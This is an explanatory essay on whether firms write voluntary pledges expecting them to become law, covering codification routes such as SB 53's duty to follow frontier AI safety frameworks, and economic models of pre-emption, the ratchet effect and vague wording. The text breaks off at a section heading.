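# Do firms write voluntary pledges expecting them to become binding law?

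## Voluntary pledges, and the ways they become law

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry to do something that no law required at the time. Companies have made pledges about pollution, personal data, the treatment of borrowers and, in recent years, the testing of powerful AI systems. An industry code is a set of pledges that a trade association or a group of firms writes for its members to sign. Industry Canada (1998), then the Canadian government's industry department, described voluntary codes in nearly the same way, as "non-legislatively required commitments" by companies and associations. Australian competition law also uses the term "industry code" for codes that the government makes mandatory, which are no longer pledges.

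Some voluntary pledges later acquire legal force. Codification is any step that makes a pledge legally binding, such as lawmakers copying its text, a regulator recognising it, or a court holding the firm to it. A firm anticipates codification if it thinks codification is likely enough to affect how it drafts the pledge. It is hard to tell whether firms do this and how it affects their promises.

A firm may expect a law without expecting its own pledge to decide what that law says. The legal scholar Patrick Leyens observes in *Self-Commitments and the Binding Force of Self-Regulation* that industries often bind themselves to keep the legislature out. A consumer bulletin from the Government of Canada lists a credible threat of legal action among the conditions in which codes work best, and warns that codes can block or delay laws that consumers need. Both remarks concern only the expectation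 that a law is coming. A firm that expects only this may promise generously in the hope that lawmakers lose interest, but a firm that expects its own words to end up in the law has a reason to choose them carefully.

### Stringency and vagueness

Stringency is how much a pledge or a law requires a firm to change what it does. A bank's promise to answer every complaint within a year is clear, but its stringency is very low.

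A pledge is vague when its wording leaves it unclear whether given conduct keeps or breaks it. Under their 2004 code, Australian banks promised to "exercise the care and skill of a diligent and prudent banker" when judging whether a borrower could repay. Fraser, Loxton and Stratton describe in *Guarantors owed a duty of care under the Code of Banking Practice* how that clause came before Victoria's Court of Appeal in 2015, in a dispute over a loan to buy an apartment-management business. The wording alone doesn't show whether the clause requires a lot of a bank or only a little.

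Regulators have long treated unclear wording and failure to deal with a hazard as separate problems with separate remedies. In *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, considered private standards that deal adequately with a hazard but are unclearly written. It told agencies to keep the substance of such a standard and work on the wording with the committee that wrote it. Agencies should seek a better standard if the existing one does not deal with the hazard.

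### The routes to legal force

A voluntary pledge becomes law most directly when lawmakers adopt its text. Australia's Food and Grocery Code, which governs how supermarkets treat their suppliers, began as an industry draft. The government put it into law in 2015 as a voluntary code that bound only the companies that signed it, and four did. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) reports that a review found the code ineffective, partly because signatories could withdraw at any time and faced no civil penalties. A mandatory version with penalties took effect on 1 April 2025 for supermarket groups with more than A$5 billion in annual revenue. It kept much of the old structure and added terms such as a ban on retribution against suppliers who complain.

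A regulation can also refer to a private standard without reproducing it. American safety rules for child gates do this, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) explains in *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures*. When ASTM, a private standards organisation, revises its voluntary standard, it notifies the Commission, which has 90 days to reject the revision for not improving safety. If the Commission does nothing, the revision becomes law 180 days after the notice, or on a later date that the Commission sets. The 2025 revision, which bans built-in pet doors because children can trap their heads in them, went through this process and has an effective date of 19 July 2026.

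A pledge can also gain legal weight when a regulator recognises it without making it compulsory. In January 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and other signatories of the EU's voluntary code on disinformation asked for it to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) reports that, for the largest platforms, full adherence may now count as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the Act, and that annual independent audits will check compliance. Platforms don't have to sign, but those that don't must still satisfy the Act by some other means, without a recognised code to cite.

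California took another course with AI, requiring large developers to follow their own published safety policies. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Several developers had published one before any law required it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the act's text, reproduced in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws, a large developer must write, publish and "comply with" its own framework, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer largely chooses the content. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official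 analysis of the bill, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

Finally, a court or an agency can enforce the promise without any new law. In *National Australia Bank v Rose* (2016), a bank had taken guarantees from a man without telling him aloud about certain written warnings, although the banking code required it to. Herbert Smith Freehills, in *Court finds Code of Banking Practice requires notice for guarantees to be "markedly" prominent*, reports that the code's terms were accepted to be terms of the guarantees. The breach of the code was therefore a breach of contract, and the court put the guarantor's loss at the full amount of the guarantees (Fitzroy Legal Service, *The Law Handbook 2024*, 2024). *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a Canadian study, points out that a claimant can also use failure to follow a relevant code to establish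 negligence, which does not require a contract with the firm.

American regulators also punish broken promises as deception. In a 2012 case against Google over tracking cookies in the Safari browser, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited the company's statement that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. The $22.5 million penalty rested on Google's breach of an earlier FTC order, so it doesn't show what the penalty would be for breaking an industry code alone. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the same power applies to AI companies' pledges, since the FTC can act on a promise made in a blog post as well as on one in a contract.

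Firms can refuse some of these steps but not others. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can approve a financial industry's code, and some of its terms can become enforceable code provisions, whose breach is also a breach of the law. According to ASIC's *Proposed changes to the Banking Code of Practice* (2023), each such provision needs the agreement of the code's owner, and the banks' association did not fully support designating any. The disinformation code became a benchmark at its signatories' request. ASTM has to send a notice before its revision can become law. Under SB 53, a large developer has no comparable veto, though it has freedom in what it writes. Firms would presumably draft more cautiously where they cannot refuse later, but this is an inference from the rules, not evidence of how firms behave.

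The table lists the industries the evidence comes from. Its third column gives the year a pledge gained legal force or, for chemicals, the year of a law on related hazards.

| Industry | Pledge | Law or legal force | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Responsible Care programme: Canada 1985, United States 1988 | 1992, US process-safety rule | Separate rule on overlapping hazards, not a copy |
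| Banking, Australia | Banking code, 1993 | 2016, court ruling; 2018, ASIC approval | Contract term; approved code |
| Online platforms, EU | Disinformation code, 2018 | 2025 | Recognised code |
| Online advertising, US | Network Advertising Initiative code, 2000 | 2012, FTC case | Deception |
| Workplace safety, US | Private consensus standards, before 1970 | 1971 | Regulator adopted private standards |
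| Food labelling | Manufacturers' daily-amount nutrition labels, from the mid-2000s | 2014, Mexico | Label format taken into regulation |
| Frontier AI | White House commitments and first company frameworks, 2023 | 2025 in the EU; 2026 in California | Recognised code; duty to follow a published policy |

The AI row has two routes because the EU chose recognition. A developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

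### Three predictions

If firms expect their pledges to become law, the pledges might change in at least three ways, each of which could happen without the others.

Firms that expect their pledges to become law might make weaker promises, fewer promises, or none. A firm that already performs well might keep quiet about it, for fear that lawmakers will make its results from a good year the minimum for every firm.

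Firms that expect a pledge to become binding might word it more vaguely, to leave room for argument if a court or regulator ever applies it. But a firm that may face penalties for breaking its own policy also benefits from knowing exactly what would break it, and its lawyers may prefer a narrow, precise promise to a broad, vague one. A narrow, precise pledge would confirm the prediction about stringency but refute the one about vagueness.

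Firms might also promise what suits established companies. Even a stringent, precise pledge can favor them, for instance by requiring an expensive test that large companies already run and small rivals cannot afford. In 1978 ACUS warned that consumers, employees and small businesses were hard to represent on the committees that write private standards, and that seeking consensus could produce standards acceptable to business but unsuitable as regulation. It asked agencies to look for anti-competitive effects before adopting a private standard. A pledge that favors established companies does not prove that they planned it that way, because they may simply have written down what they already do.

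### What would show anticipation

A law that follows a pledge is weak evidence of what the firm expected. The same scandal can produce both the pledge and the law. Lawmakers in a hurry may also adopt whatever text is available, to the surprise of the people who wrote it. And the pledges that became law are the ones people remember, which makes codification look more predictable than it was. Australian banks have had a code since 1993, and ASIC first approved a version of it in July 2018. Showing that the 1993 drafters expected that approval would take strong evidence. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, which shows where it looked for a model but not what the developers foresaw.

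Drafting records, such as successive drafts, minutes and legal advice, are better evidence, but firms seldom release them. A participant's later account is a poor substitute, though it can settle some points. The Australian Food and Grocery Council (AFGC), a trade body for suppliers, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that from 2014 it negotiated the grocery code with Coles, Woolworths and the federal government. The negotiators almost certainly knew the code would have legal force, since they were drafting it with the government and it would bind its signatories under statute. The AFGC's account doesn't show whether any of them expected a mandatory code with penalties ten years later.

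The next kind of evidence is what firms said at the time of drafting. Hindsight doesn't affect these statements, but a firm lobbying for or against a bill has a strong reason to slant what it says about its own pledges. Timing also limits what the statements prove. The platforms' request of January 2025 shows that they accepted legal recognition by then, but not what they thought when they first signed the disinformation code.

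Changes to a pledge's text are useful evidence if one can date when legal force became likely and compare the versions before and after. But texts also change for more mundane reasons. When the Australian banks' association revised its code after a review in 2021, one of its stated principles was to restate existing law as little as possible. Counting the deleted promises would suggest a retreat even where customers kept the same rights under statute. Changes to AI developers' frameworks should be easier to track. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, but SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public and the state's attorney general will be able to read those justifications, so they should be treated with some suspicion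 as evidence of motive.

The most convincing test is to compare pledges that might become law with similar ones that had no prospect of it. The child-gate standard allows only a weak version of this comparison. ASTM notified the Commission of its 2021 and 2022 revisions, and both became law. It did not notify the Commission of the 2023 revision, which stayed voluntary, but that revision only clarified where a warning label had to stand apart from other warnings, and the Commission judged that it had no effect on safety. Such a small change cannot show whether the committee writes differently when it does not expect its text to become law. A better comparison would use substantial pledges on the same subject, preferably by the same firms, in places where the likelihood of binding law differs. It would still miss firms that expected a law and chose to pledge nothing, because they leave no text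 to compare.

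## The view that firms pledge in order to prevent a law

A firm that sees a law coming may make a pledge so that legislators do not bother to pass the law. Economists call this pre-emption. Such a firm need not expect its pledge to become law, because the pledge is meant to prevent one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this idea mathematically and tested it on American pollution data. Their 1998 working paper quotes people in industry who openly stated this motive. The technical director of the American home-appliance makers' association said that an industry as conspicuous as his could avoid regulation only if it could "move faster than the government". In 1995 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that six large securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to try to head off legal restrictions.

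### How a pledge can keep a law away

The model concerns pollution, though Maxwell and colleagues think the same logic applies to other kinds of restraint. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning has a fixed cost, because people must find out how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. If consumers campaign, both sides spend money on lobbying, and their spending determines how much further the law requires firms to cut pollution. The firms then make and sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

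Suppose that a law would bring consumers 10 units of benefit and that organising would cost them 4. They would gain 6 by campaigning. If the firms have already made a pledge worth 6, consumers can have 6 without doing anything, so they have no reason to organise. (This leaves out what consumers would spend on lobbying, which would make the necessary pledge smaller still.)

Without the threat of a law, the firms would pledge nothing. Cutting pollution costs them money, and in the model it wins them no customers, because consumers cannot tell one firm's emissions from another's. With the threat, they pledge 6, which is less than the 10 a law would have imposed, and they save their own lobbying costs. The pledge makes staying out of politics more attractive, whereas a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make entry less attractive.

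Maxwell and colleagues also argue that consumers gain. If firms have already cut some pollution, a campaign for a law would build on those cuts and end with a larger total cut, so the firms' pledge has to be worth as much to consumers as that outcome. The result holds as long as neither side's lobbying greatly changes how well the other's works and consumers correctly judge what a pledge is worth to them.

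If organising is free, a pledge has to be worth the full 10, and the firms save only the cost of lobbying. Sometimes that saving is enough to make pledging worthwhile, but if it isn't, the firms pledge nothing and fight the law instead. If organising costs 10 or more, nobody will campaign and the firms have no need to pledge. Pledges should therefore grow as organising gets cheaper, though firms may stop pledging altogether once it is cheap enough. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups.

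When a law will come whatever the firms do, a pledge cannot prevent it. A pledge may also leave the firms worse off. In the model, each unit of voluntary restraint reduces what the law demands by less than one unit, so a firm that acts early and gets the law anyway faces more total restraint than if it had waited. This is close to the ratchet effect, the tendency to promise less when good performance today raises the requirement tomorrow. If firms keep making costly pledges after a law has become inevitable, they must have some reason other than preventing it.

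### When the law is only a possibility

In most cases, a campaign for a law might fail. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, added this possibility to a simpler version of the model. If a law would be worth *M* to campaigners, organising costs them *k*, and a campaign succeeds with probability *p*, a pledge must be worth *M* − *k*/*p* to them to stop the campaign. With the numbers above, that is 10 − 4 = 6 if success is certain and 10 − 8 = 2 if the campaign has an even chance.

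A likelier law does not always produce a bigger pledge. As the chance of a law rises, so does the industry's cost of preventing it, and for a while that cost can rise faster than the expected cost of the law itself. The table below applies Lyon and Maxwell's formula to a case where organising costs only 1 unit and a law is again worth 10. In their model, the industry's cost is the square of the restraint, so the law would cost it 100.

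| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Pledge needed to stop it | Cost of that pledge | Expected cost of pledging nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Pledge |
| 50% | 8.0 | 64 | 50 | No pledge |
| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Pledge |

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that firms may take some voluntary action early on, go quiet, then act again as the law gets close. This makes the view harder to test, because an industry that goes quiet while a bill gains support might have stopped believing in the threat, or might have decided that satisfying campaigners through voluntary action had become too expensive.

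Both models also assume that firms cannot undo their voluntary steps, such as building cleaner equipment or selling an environmental group the right to dictate how they log a forest. Maxwell and colleagues state that voluntary restraint without such commitment has no strategic effect. Many real pledges are only statements about the future, which a firm can revise or quietly abandon. Consumers who understood this would presumably want more than a pledge before they gave up on a law, or would stay ready to campaign for one.

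Thomas Lyon points out in the magazine *Regulation* (2003) that citizens who accept a pledge keep the political resources they would have spent seeking a law, and can use them later if the industry's efforts disappoint. He presents this as a reason to think that preventing a law this way does the public little harm. It also means that a pledge that seems to have prevented a law may only have postponed it.

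### Getting a whole industry to pledge

The example treated the industry as a single firm. If each firm decides alone, it would rather leave the restraint needed to prevent the law to its competitors. Maxwell and colleagues find that some prevention is still possible, since a firm will contribute a little if its own contribution decides whether the law is prevented. But firms acting separately sometimes fail to prevent a law that they would have prevented together. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let industries coordinate on pollution pledges.

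The problem gives trade associations an obvious role. Lyon's main example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which companies had to join to belong to the industry's American association. But in 2003 he judged that American companies' climate pledges were hard to explain as attempts to prevent a law, because industries were divided on the subject and companies that could cut emissions cheaply stood to profit from a law.

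Firms may also negotiate with a regulator before they commit. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a working paper for research published in 1998, models such a bargain. If a law would cost a firm $10 million and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs it less than $5 million. At an 80% chance, it should accept anything under $8 million. The regulator can accept less pollution control than the law would deliver, because the agreement is certain and saves administrative costs. Segerson and Miceli show that with one firm there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature, and that the two sides generally agree on more pollution control when the law is more likely to pass.

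This model has no counterpart to Lyon and Maxwell's quiet period, because a regulator and a firm can agree on a compromise however likely a law is. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry gains nothing from a pledge unless it is enough to stop a campaign completely. One would therefore expect pledges negotiated with a government to track the threat of a law more closely than pledges that an industry announces by itself.

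Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can also make a negotiated agreement less likely when there are several firms. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a single collective target or face an emissions tax. They found that some firms still have reason to take part, even though others benefit without contributing.

More recent theory considers timing. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a continuing contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When the regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to pre-empt regulation, while the activists keep up boycotts to make regulation more likely. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A firm might find self-regulation worthwhile because of the delay,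 even if it expects to be regulated eventually.

### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. A 1986 law had made manufacturers report their releases of several hundred chemicals, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. This made it much easier for campaigners to learn who was polluting, so the model predicts that firms would reduce their releases. Releases of the 17 chemicals did fall by 40% between 1987 and 1992. But there are no figures from before the reporting law, so nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

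The main test therefore compares states. The researchers measured the threat of regulation by counting members of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per 1,000 residents. A state with many members already has people who care about pollution and an organisation they can use, so a campaign there should be easier to start. Because pollution might affect who joins or where they live, the researchers used the membership predicted from other facts about each state, such as education and voting.

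The 1998 version of the paper reports that one more member per 1,000 residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average, relative to the value of the goods that the main polluting industries shipped. This effect is modest, because one more member is a large increase over the state average of 2.2 per 1,000, and the 5% difference is about half of the improvement that the same analysis attributes to the passing of a single year.

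States' pollution rates also moved closer together, except in Montana, where the rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising there remained too expensive, and mention that the Anaconda copper company long dominated the state. This is consistent with the model, but the evidence comes from only one state.

A government programme gives this view some support. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 fell 42% from 1991 to 1994, against 22% for the other chemicals on the register. Maxwell and colleagues think that companies may have read the request as a warning of regulation. Companies could also have hoped for gentler treatment under existing rules. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the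 Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the EPA called taking part "enforcement neutral", but they note that a later EPA programme openly let participants report less often and gave them more flexible permits.

The weak point of the state comparison is that it uses membership in environmental groups to measure the threat of a law. Members also complain to local newspapers, work in factories and own shares, so firms may respond to them even if no law is in prospect. Share prices of companies on the register fell when the first figures came out, and the companies that lost the most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Pressure from investors could explain those cuts without any fear of legislation.

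The data also measure firms' emissions rather than their pledges. Firms might cut emissions ahead of a law without making any pledge, for instance to spread the cost over several years. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* describes research which found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. If that is right, the threat matters, as the model predicts, but firms may not respond to it by making pledges.

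### Whether pledges reduce the demand for a law

For the strategy to work, people who want a law have to want it less once they hear about a pledge. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The experiments covered six environmental issues, as *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes.

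The researchers asked people whether they supported a strict regulation, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. In the description, either half or all of the industry's companies took part, and they promised either a little or a lot, such as packaging with 30% or 70% recycled content. Even modest efforts reduced support for regulation in all three groups, including the activists, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

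Malhotra (2019) gives results from simulations the team ran. Each figure is the share of cases in which the side favouring regulation prevailed.

| What companies do | Regulation's supporters prevail |
|---|---|
| No voluntary effort | 68% |
| All companies promise a little | 16% |
| All companies promise a lot | 4% |

A modest promise from every company produced about four-fifths of the reduction that a demanding promise from every company did. A demanding promise from only half of the companies made little difference. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning environmental promises with little substance, may be effective.

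This is good evidence that pledges can weaken support for a law, but it casts some doubt on the theory's more optimistic parts. In the worked example, consumers stop pressing for a law only when they receive something worth 6 to them. The people in these experiments cared more about how many companies took part than about what the companies would do. An industry that understood this would write a code that every member could sign easily, which probably means a weak one. Firms that wanted to prevent a law would still promise something, but perhaps not much, and the argument that consumers gain from the exchange would no longer hold.

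The experiments are also limited because participants answered soon after reading a description of the companies' efforts. In a real dispute, they would also hear from campaigners who called the pledge inadequate, and they would have years to see whether companies kept it. And the results show that the strategy could work, but not that firms have it in mind when they write pledges.

### The European carmakers' promise

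Some governments have dropped plans after industries made promises. Böhringer and Rutherford report that voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend proposed carbon dioxide taxes. The European car industry is an example of how such a promise can fail.

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut new cars' average emissions to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. European governments had already set a goal of 120 grams, so the industry was offering part of what a law might have sought, much as the firms in the example offer 6 to avoid 10. New cars still averaged about 154 grams in 2008. In 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that set a target of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, with fines for manufacturers that missed it.

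If the carmakers meant to prevent a law for good, they failed. Under the theory, there are two plausible reasons. First, they forecast what they would sell ten years later instead of investing up front, so their promise lacked the commitment the model requires. Second, the promise set one average for the whole industry, so a company could keep selling heavy, powerful cars and hope that others would bring the average down. The 2009 regulation instead gave each manufacturer its own target.

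But the carmakers may have got what they wanted, because eleven years passed between their 1998 promise and the regulation, and even a manufacturer that expected a law could have valued the delay. It's hard to know whether the promise caused the delay. Without it, the EU might have legislated around 2000, or governments protective of their car industries might have blocked a law for just as long. The sequence of events is consistent with a successful delay, a failed attempt at prevention, or an honest promise that proved too expensive to keep. Only records of what the companies expected in 1998 could distinguish between these explanations.

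## The view that firms hold back because a pledge can become the legal minimum

If lawmakers might copy a pledge into law, a generous pledge can commit a firm to spending far more than it intended. A firm that expects this has a reason to promise less than it could deliver. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and they first worked it out for factories in centrally planned economies, which had output targets instead of pledges.

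### Factories and planners

A planner setting a factory's target for next year will naturally look at what the factory made this year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager who beats the target earns a bonus now but gets a harder target later, and must weigh the two. Weitzman modelled that choice with a known rule linking each new target to past performance.

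In practice, planners rarely tie themselves to such a rule, so Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole let the planner change the terms at will in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), a working paper for an article published in 1985. Their planner doesn't know whether a factory is productive. The planner offers a bonus for output above a quota, sees how much the factory produces, and then sets new terms for a second period.

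A productive factory earns a profit only while the planner thinks it may be unproductive, because the planner must then offer terms that an unproductive factory could survive. Once the planner knows the truth, it can tighten the terms until the profit is gone. The productive factory therefore has a reason to produce less in the first period so that it looks unproductive. The planner can still induce it to reveal its productivity, but may have to offer a bigger initial bonus than would make sense if there were no second period.

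Freixas and colleagues expected the same problem in taxation and in other long relationships where one side learns about the other. It seems to apply to lawmaking too, since one legislature generally can't stop the next from requiring whatever firms have shown they can do.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people do hold back in this way, at least in some conditions. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied workers who have reason to fear that their employer will respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects, with workers limiting their output, when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. Presumably workers can risk looking productive if other employers would hire them. A firm under a single national regulator is more like the worker with only one possible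 employer, though a wage experiment is very different from lawyers drafting a company's safety policy.

### What a pledge gives away

The ratchet effect applies to pledges only if regulators learn something from them. A pledge by the chemical company DuPont may be an example. In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, called for production of CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence in March 1988 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to end production by 2000. Thomas Lyon argues in *Regulation* that regulators learned from DuPont's pledge that the cost was lower than they had thought. In his view, if one company could stop voluntarily, governments could force the others to stop at modest expense.

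The new science might have led governments to tighten the treaty anyway. DuPont also didn't hold back. It had a large lead in developing substitutes, so it stood to gain when the treaty forced everyone to switch. The case somewhat supports the idea that regulators learn from pledges, but it also suggests that some firms want regulators to learn from them.

The aluminium company Alcoa came closer to expressing the fear behind the ratchet effect. In March 2003 the head of its energy division spoke in favour of compulsory climate legislation, but stressed that any allocation of emission permits should take past progress into account, such as Alcoa's 22.5% cut from a 1990 benchmark. A law that based permits on current emissions would have given Alcoa fewer of them because it had acted early. Alcoa's request shows that it saw this danger, but it had already made its cuts, so the request does not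 show that the danger led it to do less.

A pledge also reveals less than a factory's output does. The planner could count the goods, but a regulator who reads a pledge learns only what the firm says it intends to do. The ratchet effect should therefore be stronger for firms that publish their results, or that have visibly begun to carry out their pledges, than for firms that only announce a goal.

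### A worked example

Suppose that a pledge of stringency *s* brings a firm a reputation gain worth 5*s* and costs *s*²/2 to carry out for one period, so each improvement costs more than the last. The firm wants to maximize 5*s* − *s*²/2. Each extra unit of stringency adds 5 to the gain and about *s* to the cost, so the firm should stop at *s* = 5.

Now suppose there is a chance *p* that lawmakers turn the pledged level into law for *T* further periods. The firm would bear the same cost in each of those periods but gain no more reputation, since few people admire a company for obeying the law. Its expected payoff is

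5*s* − *s*²/2 − *pT* × *s*²/2.

An extra unit of stringency still adds 5 to the firm's reputation, but now adds (1 + *pT*)*s* to its expected costs. The best pledge is therefore 5/(1 + *pT*). With an even chance of a law (*p* = 1/2) that lasts four periods (*T* = 4), the best pledge is 5/3, or about 1.7, a third of what the firm would otherwise have promised.

| Chance that the pledge becomes law | Best pledge if the law lasts 4 periods | Best pledge if it lasts 10 periods |
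|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A firm could have good reason to write its pledge cautiously even if it thinks the pledge is unlikely to become law. A 10% chance of that is enough to halve the pledge if the law would last ten periods.

But suppose lawmakers have already settled on a level of 4, perhaps because another country uses it. The law will then cost the firm 8 in each period, or 32 over four periods, whatever it pledges, so the firm should ignore that cost and go back to *s* = 5, even if the law is certain to pass. The pledge's influence on the law is the deterrent, and the likelihood of a law matters only if the pledge has such influence. Evidence for this view must therefore show that firms not only expected regulation but also expected lawmakers to take the level from their pledges.

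Once a law is inevitable, firms stop trying to prevent it. But a firm that held back because it feared its pledge might become the legal minimum can promise more after lawmakers have set that minimum without relying on its pledge.

The example probably exaggerates the effect for many firms, because it assumes that without a law the firm would carry out its pledge for one period and then stop. If the firm would instead have kept its pledge, and been admired for it, in all four later periods, the law takes away the admiration but adds no cost beyond what the firm had already planned for. With an even chance of a law, the best pledge then rises from 1.7 to 3. A possible law is therefore a greater risk to firms that expect to want a way out of their pledges than to firms that intend to keep them.

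### A leader that moves before the regulator

A firm may have a reason to hold back even if the regulator doesn't copy its pledge. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) studies a market in which two firms sell products of different quality and the government is about to set a minimum. Quality here can mean environmental performance.

*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, covers the case where neither firm can commit itself before the regulator acts. The minimum then leads both firms to raise their quality, lower their prices and sell more. Society as a whole is better off, but the firms together earn less because their products are more alike and they have to compete harder on price.

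The result changes if the leading firm can commit to a quality level first, for instance by building a plant that is expensive to alter. The regulator sees this and then sets the minimum, which the weaker firm has to meet. Lutz and colleagues find that the leader's commitment leads the regulator to set a weaker minimum, and that welfare falls.

The leader can secure a lower legal minimum by holding its own product to a lower standard. A high minimum would then make the two firms' products so similar that price competition would keep the weaker firm from covering its costs. A regulator that wants to keep both firms in the market therefore has to set a lower minimum.

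The table illustrates this with a simple market of the same general kind as Lutz and colleagues', but the figures are not theirs. Consumers are spread evenly from those who care nothing about quality to those who care a lot, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its quality. The regulator wants the highest total welfare but won't drive the weaker firm out of the market. Both quality rows are scaled so that the leader's quality without a standard is 100.

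| | No standard | Regulator moves first | Leader moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 100 | 104 | 96 |
| Weaker firm's quality | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Leader's profit | 100 | 65 | 66 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 107 | 103 |

The leader weakens the minimum only slightly by moving first, and it recovers very little of its lost profit. Nearly all of the lost welfare comes from the leader's own lower quality. Society is still better off than with no standard, though other assumptions could change the sizes of these effects.

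The regulator in this example has full information and sets a weaker minimum because the leader has changed which minimum is best. In the ratchet model, the planner sets weak terms because it doesn't know how productive the factory is. Better information about costs would solve the planner's problem, but it wouldn't lead this regulator to set a stricter minimum.

Lutz and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the social benefits of self-regulation. They also warn against long delays between when a legislature orders new rules and when they take effect, since a leader can use that time to commit itself. But this model, like the models of preventing a law, assumes a real commitment. If the leader has only published a statement, the regulator can set a high minimum and expect the leader to improve its product in response. The model is therefore probably a poor guide to most pledges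 about conduct.

### Vague words

A firm can also hold back by keeping its promise vague. If it promises "rigorous testing", the public may imagine a great deal of testing, so the firm gets much of the reputation gain now. If the pledge later becomes law, the firm can still argue that the words require very little.

Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier model a leader who commits to a range of actions instead of a single one, which partly resembles a vague pledge. Their example is a fishing company whose competitors can see how many boats it sends out but not how much it plans to catch, so the company has in effect promised only to keep its catch below a certain amount. A vague pledge leaves even more open, because nobody can be sure where the range ends.

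A vague pledge is risky because someone else may later decide what it means. In the worked example, with an even chance of a law lasting four periods, the firm's best clear pledge gives it an expected payoff of about 4.2. Suppose it promises "rigorous testing" instead. The public takes this to mean a level of 3, which is worth 15 to the firm, but the firm only carries out a level of 1. The firm's expected payoff is 13.5 if a regulator would read the words as a 1, and −10.5 if a regulator would read them as a 5. The vague promise is the better choice only if the firm puts the chance of the stricter reading below about 39%.

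Uncertainty about the law raises the firm's average cost here, because costs rise faster than stringency. A law certain to be set at a stringency of 3 would cost the firm 4.5 a period. An even chance of a law set at 1 or 5 has the same average stringency but would cost 6.5 a period on average.

A harsh reading may also be more likely than the firm expects when it writes the pledge. Courts and regulators often examine a pledge after something has gone wrong, when a lenient reading is hard to defend in public. They may also consider what the firm was doing when it made the pledge. If it tested its products thoroughly, a regulator can argue that this is what "rigorous" meant in the pledge, so vague wording gives little protection to a firm known for good practice.

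Fear that a pledge will become law gives firms a fairly consistent reason to promise less. It makes them vaguer only if they expect to have some say over how others interpret the wording. Otherwise, they would do better with a clear, modest promise.

### One firm among many

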